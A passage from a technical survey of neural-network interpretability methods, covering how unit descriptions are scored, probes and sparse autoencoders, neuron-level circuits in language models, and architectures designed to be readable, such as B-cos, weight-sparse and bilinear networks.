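Another popular score is the AUC, the probability that a random input with the property gets a higher output than a random input without it. The bird unit has an AUC of 0.99 but an F1 of only 0.17, because most of the pictures that turn it on show no bird. Oikarinen and colleagues ran sanity checks on ways to score descriptions of units, deleting half of the correct labels or adding wrong ones. They found that F1 passes these checks but AUC does not.

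### New data and sparse autoencoder features

Step 4 of the procedure tests a probe on new inputs, but these usually come from the same source as the training inputs. Kriegeskorte and Douglas distinguish several levels of generalisation for classifiers trained on brain recordings. If a classifier is trained on responses to one cat picture and one dog picture, and it separates new recordings of responses to the same two pictures, this shows only that the pictures produce different activity, which is already true in the retina. To support a claim about cats and dogs, the classifier must also work on pictures of other cats and dogs. A stronger claim requires testing it on a different kind of picture, such as artificial images with only some of the animals' features.

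A sparse autoencoder might help a language-model probe generalise. People can often describe the autoencoder's features, and a probe that uses "mentions of living rooms" should be less likely to rely on irrelevant patterns than one that uses thousands of raw coordinates. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* on 113 yes-or-no properties, such as whether a New York address is in a particular borough or whether a headline made the front page. For each property, they picked the 16 or 128 autoencoder features whose mean activations differed most between examples with and without the property, and fitted a logistic regression on them. They compared these probes with five ordinary methods, including logistic regression on the raw activations of Gemma-2-9B.

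They tested whether adding autoencoder probes helps someone who already has ordinary probes and picks the method with the best validation score. With plenty of balanced data, this person would choose an autoencoder probe for 14 of the 113 properties and get slightly worse results on average than with ordinary probes alone. Autoencoder probes also gave no meaningful advantage with as few as two training examples, with very unequal classes, or with up to half of the labels corrupted.

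The most relevant test measured how well probes trained on ordinary data worked on a different kind of input. Three of the eight datasets used text in a different language, three altered the form of names or replaced historical figures with cartoon characters, and two were deliberately difficult versions of standard language tests. Logistic regression on the raw activations generally did better than the autoencoder probe. This result only compares two kinds of probe on eight datasets, so it doesn't establish that raw probes transfer well in general.

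The autoencoder features had descriptions, so Kantamneni and colleagues could look for the reason. One probe had to detect the phrase "living room" in English sentences. Its eight strongest features included one for living rooms and one for objects and materials in scientific experiments, presumably by an accident of the training data. Keeping only the most relevant feature raised this probe's AUC on the changed inputs by 0.024, and the same change raised the AUC by 0.052 for a probe of another property. For a third property, they concluded that the probe needed all eight features. The descriptions made it easier to see what the probes relied on, although the probes were no better.

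### Properties without labels

The choice of labelled examples also affects which property a probe detects. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of a probe for politicians. If the training data contain only the names of politicians and of other people, the probe may find a unit that responds to anything political, including "The Democratic Party". If the data contain politicians' names and random words, it may find a unit that responds to any person, because few random words are names. Both probes could have excellent test scores. A unit with high recall but low precision may represent something broader than the label, and one with high precision but low recall may represent something narrower, such as French nouns when the label is French.

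Alain and Bengio describe a probe as a way to ask whether a part of the network contains any information about a given factor. Someone has to choose that factor and find labelled examples of it. Probing will therefore never reveal a property that nobody has thought of or that has no name, however strongly the layer represents it.

A probe with k = 1 can find the best unit for French among thousands, but it can't establish that "the French unit" is a good name. That unit might respond just as strongly to chess notation, and labelled texts without any chess would not reveal this.

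## When a single unit can be read directly

Researchers use a probe to find units that carry a chosen property. To name a unit, they have to start with the unit instead, write a description of it, and check that description against the unit's outputs, including its outputs for inputs that don't fit the description.

### Writing a description and scoring it

In 2023, Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI automated both steps for the units of language models. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, summarise the procedure:

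1. Run a large amount of text through the network and collect the five excerpts that activate the unit most.
2. Show them to GPT-4, a large language model, and ask what they have in common. The answer is the description.
3. Give GPT-4 the description and five to ten new excerpts, and ask it to predict the unit's outputs.
4. Compute the correlation between the predictions and the real outputs.

Oikarinen and Weng recommend using different models for steps 2 and 3. If one model does both and makes the same mistake about a concept each time, a description that would mislead a person can still get a high score.

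The formula in step 4 matters too. Oikarinen and colleagues point out that nearly all published methods compare two lists, one with the unit's output for each input and one with how well the description fits each input. They illustrate the problem with a unit that switches on for pets and six pictures, which show a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo:

| Description | Active pictures that fit it | Fitting pictures that activate the unit | Overlap (both / either) |
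|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 67% | 100% | 67% |
| cat | 33% | 100% | 33% |
| pet | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| animal | 100% | 50% | 50% |

Checking whether a description fits a unit's top pictures means using the second column, which can't distinguish "pet" from "animal". Only the overlap identifies "pet" as the right answer, because the third column can't distinguish it from "dog" or "cat".

Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 formulas by deleting and adding labels, and only five passed: F1, correlation, cosine similarity, the overlap, and the area under the precision-recall curve.

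However, correlation passes only on a fair sample of inputs. Bills and colleagues took half of their test excerpts from those that activate the unit most and the other half at random. On such samples, correlation often fails to detect wrong labels. Suppose a unit responds to one input in a thousand, and its description fits those inputs and an equal number of others. The chance that 25 random inputs include any of the others is about 2.5%, so the description will usually look perfect. Over a large random sample, its correlation would be only about 0.71.

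Oikarinen and colleagues also scored descriptions of units whose correct names they knew, such as those in a classifier's last layer. They measured how well each formula ranked correct descriptions above wrong ones, where 1 is a perfect score. Correlation scored 0.88 on ordinary samples, the best of all the formulas, but only 0.66 on samples with extra top examples.

### What the strongest examples leave out

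A description based on the examples that produce a unit's highest outputs may be accurate for those examples but miss most of what the unit does. Oikarinen and Weng zeroed the output of each unit in ResNet-50 in turn and measured how this changed the classifier's accuracy and loss on 50,000 photographs. On average, the 100 photographs that produced a unit's highest outputs accounted for only 1.5% of its total effect, and the top 10% accounted for 31%.

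A photograph among the top 100 still matters nearly eight times as much as an average one. Some of the remaining effect may come from the test itself, since setting a unit to zero removes its usual output even where there is nothing it responds to. But a unit's lower outputs can have a different meaning from its highest ones. One unit in the last block responds most strongly to snow and skiing and more weakly to dog-like animals, which don't appear in its top photographs.

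Oikarinen and Weng therefore describe a unit as a weighted sum of concepts:

predicted output = w₁·P(concept 1 | x) + w₂·P(concept 2 | x) + …

Each P is the probability that a concept is present in the photograph x. It comes either from labels or from SigLIP, a model that scores how well a text fits an image. A regression with a penalty on large weights selects promising concepts, and a search then adds them one at a time, up to ten, as long as the predictions improve. The description of the snow unit starts with 2.78 × snowmobile + 2.60 × ski + 1.97 × sled. The method predicts a unit from concepts, which is the reverse of what a probe does.

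For ResNet-50, the predictions had an average correlation of 0.38 with the real outputs on 10,000 new photographs, compared with 0.19 for the best earlier method. A correlation of 0.38 still accounts for only about 14% of the variance. Oikarinen and Weng also ran a harder test, in which they replaced the unit's output with the predicted one and measured how well this preserved the classifier's loss. On a scale where always using the unit's average output scores 0 and perfect predictions score 1, their descriptions scored 0.07 and the earlier ones about 0.02 at most. Bills and colleagues had found scores close to 0 for most units of a language model in this kind of test on random excerpts.

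### How a sparse autoencoder works

If single units are this hard to describe, one option is to describe something else. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a layer's activations in terms of learned features, and usually has several times as many features as the layer has units. The version that Google trained for its Gemma 2 models, Gemma Scope, works like this:

1. **Encoder.** For each learned feature, take a weighted sum of the layer's activations h, add a bias, and set the result to zero unless it exceeds a threshold learned for that feature: f = JumpReLU(W_enc·h + b_enc).
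2. **Decoder.** Multiply each feature's value by a direction of its own, and add up the results and a constant: ĥ = W_dec·f + b_dec.
3. **Loss.** Measure how far the reconstruction ĥ is from the original, and add a penalty λ for every feature that isn't zero: loss = |h − ĥ|² + λ·(number of nonzero features).
4. **Training.** Adjust the weights, biases and thresholds to lower the loss, and repeat with new activations.

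The sparsity penalty makes the autoencoder reconstruct each input with as few features as possible. Without it, the autoencoder could use many features for every input, and there would be no reason for any of them to have a clear meaning.

Every learned feature has two directions. Its row in W_enc detects it, and its column in W_dec writes it back into the layer. Suppose a layer has two units and the autoencoder has three features, with no biases:

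| Feature | Detecting direction | Threshold | Writing direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, −3/4) | 1 | (1, 0) |
| B | (−4/3, 1) | 1 | (0, 1) |
| C | (3/5, 4/5) | 4.5 | (3/5, 4/5) |

For the activations (3, 4), the three weighted sums are 0, 0 and 5, so only C is on, and the decoder returns 5 × (3/5, 4/5) = (3, 4). For (0, 5), the sums are −3.75, 5 and 4, only B passes its threshold, and the reconstruction is again exact. The second unit is on in both cases, so its output alone doesn't show whether B or C is present.

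B writes only to the second unit (its pattern), but the direction that detects B (its filter) has a negative weight on the first unit, which cancels C.

The activations (3, 4) could also come from A at a strength of 3 together with B at a strength of 4. Both explanations reconstruct the layer perfectly, but the penalty is λ for C alone and 2λ for A and B together, so training favours C. If the network had actually combined A and B, the autoencoder would be wrong and its loss would not reveal the error.

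### Learned features against units

In *The Knowledge Microscope*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025) compared learned features with units in two Gemma 2 models. The inputs were short factual statements for the models to complete, such as "The capital of Flanders is". For each unit or feature, the language model GPT-4o-mini was given the three statements with the highest activations out of 20 and wrote an interpretation. It then predicted the activations for six new statements, three with high activations and three chosen at random. The interpretability score is the correlation between these predictions and the actual activations.

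Learned features scored about 0.6 on average, about four times the score of units. Features learned from the MLP units' own activations also scored about 0.6, so the gap was not only due to some layers being easier to read than others. The most active features scored about 0.7, and the most active units scored less than 0.4.

But the six test statements are the kind of sample that Oikarinen and colleagues found unreliable. Three random statements will rarely reveal that a description is much too broad. The sample may also favour learned features for a reason unrelated to meaning. A sparse feature is zero for most statements, so GPT-4o-mini often has to predict only three high values and three zeros. A unit that gives intermediate values for random statements is harder to predict, even with an accurate description.

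In another experiment, which avoids this problem, Chen and colleagues chose five kinds of fact, such as who works for whom, and picked out the features and units associated with them. They varied the proportion of these facts among 2,591 inputs from 0% to 100%. The features' average activation rose steadily with the proportion. The units were already active at 0%, and their average activation hardly changed. This is fairly direct evidence that the features are more selective than the units, at least among facts of this sort.

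Chen and colleagues also report that deleting the most active feature lowered the probability of the right answer by about 60%, roughly three times as much as deleting a unit. This comparison isn't quite fair, because they delete a feature by replacing the layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction, minus that feature. Any reconstruction error then counts as damage from the deletion, whereas setting a unit to zero introduces no such error. Their reconstruction formula also reuses the detecting directions as writing directions, which would add to the error wherever the two differ.

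### Small circuits made of units

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) first asked how many units it takes to produce a particular behaviour in the language model Llama 3.1 8B, rather than what those units mean. In their experiments, a circuit is a set of units that largely preserves the behaviour when everything outside the set is fixed at its average activation.

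The behaviour was subject-verb agreement. After "The parents", the model should prefer "are" to "is", and after "The parent" it should prefer "is". If m is the model's score for the right verb minus its score for the wrong one, then

faithfulness = (m with only the circuit intact − m with nothing intact) / (m of the full model − m with nothing intact)

A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1. Arora and colleagues also fix the circuit's units at their average values and leave everything else intact. If the circuit contains all the relevant units, the same ratio should then be 0.

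To find the circuit, they rank units by how much they contribute to m. Integrated gradients, the usual method, needs several passes through the network for each input, and Arora and colleagues consider it noisy in deep networks. They use a method called RelP instead, which needs one pass:

score(v) = (v(x) − v(x′)) · ∂m/∂v, with the nonlinearities frozen

Here v is the unit's output, x is the original sentence, and x′ is the same sentence with the subject switched between singular and plural. Freezing means treating each nonlinearity as multiplication by the constant that gives the right output for this input.

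This helps because of how Llama's units work. Each unit takes two weighted sums of the residual stream, passes one through a nonlinearity called SiLU, and multiplies the result by the other. SiLU turns a number t into t·σ(t), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^−t). At t = −1.28, the output is −0.28 but the slope is zero, so an ordinary gradient would give the input no credit. RelP treats σ(t) as a constant, 0.22, so it credits the input with the whole output, 0.22 × −1.28 = −0.28. When the two factors are multiplied, RelP gives each half of the credit so that the total is counted only once.

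With this ranking, about 200 units (about 10² in the paper's abstract) gave almost perfect results on both tests, and circuits of learned features were no smaller. Earlier comparisons had favoured autoencoders partly because they used the wrong baseline, counting the MLP block's outputs after the block has mixed its units back into the residual stream, where no basis is privileged. Circuits made from the units themselves were about 100 times smaller than circuits made from those outputs.

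The result covers four simple sentence templates, with 40 test pairs for each. Wilam cites evidence that circuits found on templates, including small circuits, behave differently on other prompts.

In a second experiment, Arora and colleagues looked at intermediate steps of reasoning. To name the capital of the state containing Dallas, a model has to get from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. The researchers used RelP to pick out 257 units for this question, then selected 23 with meaningful automatic descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". They multiplied each group's outputs by factors between −4 and 4. For every group except "state", at least one factor changed the model's answer. When they suppressed the "Texas" group, for example, the model named the capital of a different state.

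One unit's automatically generated description is about the word "is" in sentences on state capitals. Changing this unit's output alone made the model name the state instead of its capital in most of 50 questions about state capitals.

### Controlling a behaviour without having one meaning

A unit can reliably control a behaviour even if it has several meanings, because the other meanings may never come up. For example, a unit might respond equally to plural subjects, chess notation and three other unrelated things. In a test that contains only phrases like "The parents", it works as a pure plural detector, and a circuit can use it to choose the verb form. General text contains all five things. If they are equally common and independent, the correlation between the unit's output and the presence of a plural subject is only 1/√5, or about 0.45.

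So the unit could belong to a small, faithful circuit and still get a poor interpretability score. A circuit can also be large even when each of its features has one clear meaning, since a behaviour may depend on thousands of features.

The Dallas circuit suggests that this happens in practice. The "Dallas" group includes a unit whose description is mainly about Houston, and the group that promotes the answer "Austin" includes one for words ending in "un". These units contribute to the answer, but it would be hard to guess their roles from their descriptions. The circuit also looks tidier than it is because its 23 units were chosen from 257 for their meaningful descriptions. Arora and colleagues say that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still contains too many units for a person to interpret easily.

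The two papers are harder to reconcile on the effect of deletion. Chen and colleagues found that features affect the model's answers more than units do, while Arora and colleagues found that equally small numbers of either are enough. The reconstruction error may explain part of this difference. So may Chen and colleagues' use of integrated gradients to locate units, since that method found larger circuits than RelP did in Arora and colleagues' study. The difference could also be real, because Chen and colleagues studied factual recall in Gemma and Arora and colleagues studied grammar in Llama.

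### Measuring units against their ordinary behaviour

Wilam reads units without training a second model, and tries to give every reading a unit of measurement and a margin of error. The model is OpenCoder-1.5B, which writes computer code, and the concepts are elements of the programming language Python, such as the "for" loop. A program generates three sets of prompts for each element:

- **Set A** contains the element in its proper role, such as an actual loop.
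- **Set B** contains the same word in other roles, such as "for" in a comment, in a piece of quoted text or as part of a name.
- **Set C** is ordinary code, generated without regard to any particular element.

Names, nesting, length and surrounding code vary in all three sets at rates taken from 253,398 public Python files. For each unit, set C provides the average output μ₀ and the spread σ₀. Wilam measures these separately for 20 kinds of position, because a unit may usually behave differently at a keyword than at a variable name, or near the end of a prompt than at its start. The reading for a unit is then

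average of (x − μ₀)/σ₀ over set A − average of (x − μ₀)/σ₀ over set B

where x is the unit's output at the first token of the element. A reading of 2 means that the unit responds to a real loop by two of its ordinary spreads more than it responds to the mere word. The list of readings for all 147,456 units is the element's profile.

To find the margin of error, Wilam generates sets A and B again with different surroundings and computes a second profile. The distance between the two profiles, √(2(1 − cosine)), is the noise unit for that element. Wilam reports all other differences between profiles as multiples of this unit.

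Nine checks then determine what the readings can support. If either of the first two in the table fails, nobody should read the profile at all. The others only restrict the conclusions:

| Check | Result for OpenCoder-1.5B |
|---|---|
| Does a profile remain if one shuffles the labels A and B? | No: real profiles are at least 7.2 times as large as nearly all shuffled ones |
| Do two halves of the same set produce a profile? | No: real profiles are at least 6.0 times as large |
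| Do two independent draws agree? | Yes, with a median cosine of 0.986 |
| How many prompts are enough? | 56 of 720, at the median |
| Does prompt length matter? | Yes, for eight kinds of statement, including "for" |
| Does the mix of surroundings matter? | Yes: changing it moves a profile by 2.34 noise units, at the median |
| Are the error margins right? | Typically, but too narrow for 33 of 188 elements |
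| Do A and B contain the same accompanying code? | No, for the eight compound statements tested |
| Does the lower limit on σ₀ matter? | Hardly: by at most 0.035 noise units |

"For" fails two of these checks, so its profile partly reflects the code that tends to appear with loops. When Wilam adjusted set B to match set A in this respect, the profile moved by 2.95 noise units, but roughly the same units still had the largest readings.

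For each element, Wilam calls the 5% of units with the largest readings its carriers. To test whether the model depends on them, he set them to zero and measured the loss at places where Python's grammar dictates the next token. At the end of the main training run, the loss rose by a median of 0.40 more than when he zeroed the same number of random units, which is equivalent to dividing the probability of the right token by about 1.5. For 14 of the 16 elements tested, zeroing the carriers raised the loss more than zeroing random units did on average.

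The carriers don't represent only the word "for" or only the idea of a loop. Those for ordinary loops overlap by about 25% with those for "for" in comprehensions, which build a list in a single line. The overlap would be 5% by chance, and it is about 87% between two draws of the same element. An indented loop and one at the left margin have the same role but begin with different tokens, and their carriers overlap by 49%. A linear probe could not have shown these differences in degree, because it distinguished set A from set B almost perfectly for nearly every element from the first trained checkpoint onwards.

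The readings also depend on how many kinds of position the analysis distinguishes and on the stage of training. With fewer kinds of position, the carriers overlapped with the original ones by only 73% to 87%. Profiles also changed by more than the noise between almost all neighbouring checkpoints, so a list of carriers describes a network at one point in its training.

None of this lets us label the carriers. Each element has 7,373 of them, spread over all 24 layers and concentrated among units that also carry many other elements. A high reading doesn't mean a unit can be read directly, because if loops are rare, most of the unit's high outputs may come from other code, as with the bird unit. Wilam does not claim that units are concepts, and its results come from one model and one programming language.

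### A search for single-concept units in a tabular model

Knauer and Rodner looked for units with a single meaning in TabPFN, a network that makes predictions from tables. Their tables described patients arriving at an emergency department, the concepts were diagnostic codes, and TabPFN had to predict four outcomes, such as admission to hospital. For each outcome, they searched all pairs of units and codes for the best combination of surprisal and selectivity, the two measures they use to compare a unit with other units and other concepts:

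| Outcome | Concept | Surprisal | Selectivity | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| transfer to intensive care | congenital malformations | 6.13 | 0.73 | 0.000002 |
| admission to hospital | transport accidents | 5.80 | 0.62 | 0.006 |
| death in hospital | transport accidents | 5.80 | 0.53 | 0.89 |
| critical outcome | transport accidents | 7.74 | 0.30 | 1.00 |

Two of the four results remain statistically significant after a correction for the number of pairs searched. However, the p-values assume that the codes are independent, and Knauer and Rodner acknowledge that this ignores the hierarchy among them. Most units were neither salient nor selective for any code.

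Surprisal also only reflects how units rank against each other. TabPFN has 2,304 units in the layers Knauer and Rodner examined, so a surprisal of 6.13 means that five units, including the one in the table, were associated with congenital malformations at least this strongly. The same ranking would give the same scores even if all the associations were weak, so the unit with a selectivity of 0.73 could still be a poor guide to whether a patient has such a malformation. Knauer and Rodner conclude that some units are moderately selective, but they found no grandmother cells.

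## Networks built so that their weights can be read

All of these tools are for networks that were not designed to be read. Researchers can instead change the design before training. Some replace the weighted sum with a calculation that ties the unit more closely to its weight vector. Others keep the weighted sum but simplify the connections between units.

### Units that respond to a point

A radial basis function (RBF) unit measures how close the input is to w instead of how far it extends along w:

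output = exp(−|x − w|² / 2σ²)

The constant σ sets how quickly the output falls as x moves away from w. The output is 1 at x = w and approaches zero in every direction, so w maximises the output even when the inputs are unbounded. An output of 0.5 doesn't determine the direction from w to x, but an output close to 1 means that x is nearly equal to w.

Bouhsine notes that RBF outputs shrink exponentially as the number of input coordinates grows. The squared distance from w has one term per coordinate, so it becomes large for unrelated inputs, and the exponential makes the output nearly zero. A larger σ compensates for this, but unrelated inputs with many independent coordinates all lie at about the same distance from w, so the unit hardly distinguishes between them.

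Bouhsine's own unit combines the weighted sum with the distance:

output = (w·x)² / (|w − x|² + e)

Here e is a small positive constant that prevents division by zero. To find the maximum, write x = t·w + u, with u at right angles to w. The remainder u only increases the denominator, so the best u is zero. This leaves

t²|w|⁴ / ((1 − t)²|w|² + e)

Setting the derivative with respect to t to zero gives (1 − t)|w|² + e = 0, so the maximum is at

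x = (1 + e/|w|²)·w

and its value is |w|⁴/e + |w|². Bouhsine places it at w itself, where the denominator is smallest, but the numerator is still rising there. For small e the difference is slight.

The table compares the three kinds of unit for w = (3, 4), with σ = 2 and e = 1:

| Input | Weighted sum | RBF unit | Bouhsine's unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | 25 | 1.00 | 625 |
| (3.12, 4.16) | 26 | 0.995 | 650 |
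| (7, 1) | 25 | 0.04 | 24 |
| (−1, 7) | 25 | 0.04 | 24 |
| (−147, −196) | −1,225 | 0.00 | 24 |

The last row shows how Bouhsine's unit differs from an RBF unit. Far from w, the numerator and the denominator both grow with the square of the input's length, and the output tends to |w|²·cos²θ, where θ is the angle between x and w. This limit is zero only when x and w are at right angles. An output confines the input to a bounded region only if it is above |w|², which is 25 here. Outputs above half the maximum occur only within about 1.5 of w.

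The sharpness of the peak depends on e. If e equals |w|², the maximum moves out to 2w and is only twice as high as the output far away in the same direction. Bouhsine suggests making e proportional to the number of inputs and to the variance of their noise, which could flatten the peak considerably.

Bouhsine tested ten of these units, one per digit, on handwritten digits. They got 92.38% of the test images right, compared with 92.08% for ten weighted sums. Bouhsine then reversed the sign of every weight vector. The weighted sums fell from 92.04% to 0.01%, because the reversal turns their ranking of the digits upside down. The new units fell only from 92.18% to 87.87%. (The starting figures differ slightly from those in the first comparison.)

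Bouhsine presents this as a form of robustness, but it also weakens the case for reading the units as detectors of a point. The reversal leaves the squared sum in the numerator unchanged but moves each weight vector to the opposite side of the origin, so the denominator favours the wrong inputs. The units still classify most digits correctly, so classification seems to depend mostly on the squared sum and little on closeness to w.

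In another of Bouhsine's examples, a single unit with w = (1, −1) gives zero for (0, 0) and (1, 1) and a positive output for (0, 1) and (1, 0), which no weighted sum with a threshold can do. The unit separates the inputs by whether they are at right angles to w rather than by how close they are to it, since (0, 1) gives a positive output despite being farther from w than (0, 0).

Bouhsine displays the first-layer weight vectors as pictures and finds more distinct strokes in them than in the weights of the linear classifier. A weight vector w may not be a possible picture, because it can have negative coordinates. If it is one, a unit with a sharp peak stands, in a sense, for the inputs that nearly match w. Most names cover a much wider range of inputs. For example, the same face shifted a few pixels to the left can be far away in pixel space. In deeper layers, w is a point in activation space,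 so someone has to find inputs whose activations land near it, and there may not be any.

Each unit needs about twice as many arithmetic operations as a weighted sum with ReLU. Training also failed when Bouhsine added layer normalisation, a rescaling of activations that standard transformers use. A 124-million-parameter language model with the new units reached a loss of 4.57, compared with 4.64 for a standard one. Bouhsine describes the training settings as identical but lists a learning rate three times as high for the new model, which might explain the difference. All of these results come from a single-author preprint with small tests, so they need independent confirmation.

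### Units whose output depends on alignment

B-cos units, which Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2022), in *B-cos Networks*, introduced for image classifiers, still respond to a direction, but more selectively. If c is the cosine of the angle between x and w, the output is

|x|·|c|^B·sign(c)

With B = 1, this is an ordinary weighted sum whose weight vector has length 1. A larger B reduces the output for every input that doesn't point exactly along w:

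| B | Output for (3, 4) | Output for (7, 1) or (−1, 7) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 5 | 3.5 |
| 3 | 5 | 2.5 |

With B = 2, the unit multiplies the input's length by c², the share of the input's squared length that lies along w. Doubling the input still doubles the output, so w maximises the output only if the inputs have limited length.

The output is also a weighted sum with weights that depend on the input:

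output = v(x)·x, with v(x) = |c|^(B−1)·w/|w|

Multiplying such weights through the layers gives one local weight vector for the whole network, and its product with the input is exactly the network's output. (For B above 1, this vector isn't the gradient, because c also changes with x.) ReLU networks without biases have a local weight vector with the same property. Groß, Solanki and Wolf (2026), in *B-cos GNNs*, explain why a B-cos network's vector is more informative. A B-cos unit can produce a high output only if its weights align with its input, so to raise the score for the right category, training has to turn the weights towards inputs in that category. In Böhle and colleagues' networks for small colour photographs, the local weight vectors aligned more closely with the input as B rose from 1 to 2.5.

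The formula implies that alignment makes it harder to cancel distractors, though neither paper discusses this. In the two-microphone example, the weights (1, −1) extract the singer. When the singer's sound is 1 and the fan is silent, the recordings are (1, 0), and a B-cos unit with B = 2 outputs 0.5. When the fan's sound is 5, the recordings are (6, 5), almost at right angles to the weights, and the output drops to 0.06 although the singer is just as loud. A B-cos unit that relies on cancelling therefore works badly. This favours weights that resemble the signal, but it may also reduce accuracy.

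Groß and colleagues extended the design to graph neural networks, whose inputs are sets of connected nodes, such as the atoms of a molecule. Each layer adds up the vectors of neighbouring nodes. Addition is linear, so the output is still an exact sum of one contribution per node. On three datasets with known relevant nodes, they took the highest-scoring nodes and measured their overlap with the relevant ones (both divided by either). They also compared the accuracy of the networks, as F1, with that of ordinary ones:

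| Dataset | Overlap, B-cos | Overlap, integrated gradients | F1, B-cos | F1, ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| artificial graphs with a planted shape | 0.84 | 0.54 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| molecules with a planted ring | 0.96 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| digits as graphs of image patches | 0.91 | 0.63 | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| artificial communities | – | – | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| compounds tested against lung cancer | – | – | 0.72 | 0.80 |
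| compounds tested against HIV | – | – | 0.73 | 0.79 |

B-cos networks score six to eight points lower on the real chemical datasets. Their gain on digits is less certain, since the ordinary network scores about 0.90 elsewhere in the paper. The overlap measure used on digits is also generous. It counts every patch of the digit as relevant, so a map that traces the whole digit scores well even if the network relies on one stroke. B-cos maps are much faster to compute, though, taking about 1 millisecond per graph, compared with 61 to 78 for integrated gradients.

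### Networks with very few connections

A weight vector with thousands of nonzero entries is hard to read even if we know what every input represents. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) keep the ordinary weighted sum but remove nearly all of its terms. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. They allow all weights to be nonzero at first, then gradually reduce the number allowed, to about one in a thousand in the sparsest models.

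Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained these transformers on Python code and wrote 20 tasks with two possible answers each, such as choosing whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that could still solve it with the rest of the network fixed at its average activations. These circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as circuits in a dense model with the same loss.

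The circuit for quotation marks has nine connections. One unit is positive at any opening quotation mark, and another is positive at a double mark and negative at a single one. An attention head, which copies information from earlier tokens, uses the first unit to find the opening mark and the second to determine which kind to write. A person can read both what the units respond to and how the network uses them.

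A second circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding tokens and compares the average with a threshold. Gao and colleagues predicted from this that a very long nested list would dilute the average and lead the model to write too few brackets. The model made this mistake, as did dense models of similar ability. This is strong evidence for their explanation of the circuit, because they predicted a failure that the original task didn't contain.

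However, the researchers hand-picked circuits that seemed simple, and each took about a day of work. The four main components of the quotation circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, so most of their connections serve other purposes. Only some of the circuit's parts keep the same meaning across the whole training data.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested single weights without choosing a task first:

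1. Set one weight to zero and record where in a text the model's predictions change.
2. Have a language model write a short program that picks out those places.
3. Restore the weight only at the places that the program picks out, and measure how much of the lost performance returns.
4. Restore it everywhere else instead, and measure again.

A weight passes if step 3 recovers at least 75% of the loss, step 4 recovers at most 25%, and the program picks out no more than half of all places. On repeated tests with new text, 15% of the nonzero weights in Gao and colleagues' model passed reliably. In two smaller models trained on children's stories, 9.6% passed in the sparse model and 1.5% in the dense one. In Pythia-70m, an ordinary language model, 0.4% passed.

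For one unit that responds to numbers, the method produced separate descriptions for its nine nonzero input weights, including some for one-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers. This is close to a readable weight vector. But the descriptions cover only when a weight matters, not what it computes. Also, 85% of the nonzero weights in the best model failed the test. The faithfulness of sparse circuits is also in dispute. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim cite a 2026 post titled *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* by J. Drori, who trained the pair of story models. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that fixing activations at their average is an imperfect test.

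Sparse models need by far the most computation of any design here, 100 to 1,000 times as much as dense models of similar ability, in both training and use. Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they don't expect such models ever to match the efficiency of dense ones. They have begun to train sparse models alongside a dense one and to learn translations between the two sets of activations. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model's activations, the dense model became much more likely to write the other type.

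### Layers without a separate nonlinearity

Each unit in Llama multiplies two weighted sums after passing one of them through a nonlinearity. A bilinear layer leaves that nonlinearity out, so a unit with the weight vectors w and v computes

(w·x)(v·x)

Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, use the fact that any weighted sum of such units has the form x·Qx, where the symmetric matrix Q has one entry for each pair of inputs. Unlike the local weight vector of a ReLU network, Q is the same for every input. Its eigenvectors q₁, q₂, … are at right angles to each other, and with their eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂, … they split the output into separate parts:

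x·Qx = λ₁(q₁·x)² + λ₂(q₂·x)² + …

Suppose that x₁ is 1 after a negation such as "not", that x₂ is 1 when the text leans towards a negative word such as "bad", and that both are otherwise 0. A unit that computes x₁x₂ responds only to the combination. Its two parts are

x₁x₂ = ¼(x₁ + x₂)² − ¼(x₁ − x₂)²

The parts cancel if only one of the inputs is on, but if both are on, the first part is 1 and the second is 0. Pearce and colleagues found a circuit much like this in a six-layer language model trained on simple stories. The circuit turns a tendency towards negative words into one towards positive words after a negation, as in "not bad". Its two main eigenvectors predicted its output with a correlation of 0.66 overall and 0.76 on inputs where it was active. They picked this example by hand, but two eigenvectors also gave correlations above 0.75 for most of the features they examined in three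 language models.

For handwritten digits, the Q for each digit's score had only a few large eigenvalues out of 512, and the main eigenvectors looked like strokes of the digit. The eigenvectors were much easier to interpret when the training images had added random noise. Without noise, they were concentrated on stray pixels near the edge. One likely reason is that independent noise in every pixel makes cancelling less useful, so the weights resemble the signal, as they do for a plain weighted sum with isotropic noise.

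In another test, a network had to learn a hidden rule: answer "true" for any image similar to a particular picture of a 1 or to its negative. The matrix had one large positive eigenvalue, and its eigenvector showed the picture. One eigenvector q covers both cases because its dot product with the input x is squared, so q·x and −q·x give the same result. For the same reason, an eigenvector's sign is arbitrary, and it can't distinguish an input from its opposite.

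Pearce and colleagues report that bilinear layers reach the same loss as standard layers after equal training time, and a marginally higher loss after training on equal amounts of data. Choosing which output to analyse is a harder problem. In a shallow classifier, one can use the score of each category, but in a deep network Pearce and colleagues rely on features from sparse autoencoders, so the analysis again depends on a dataset. The eigenvectors also need not be meaningful. They are at right angles to each other by construction, whereas features in superposition are not, so when many features contribute to an output, an eigenvector may mix several of them.
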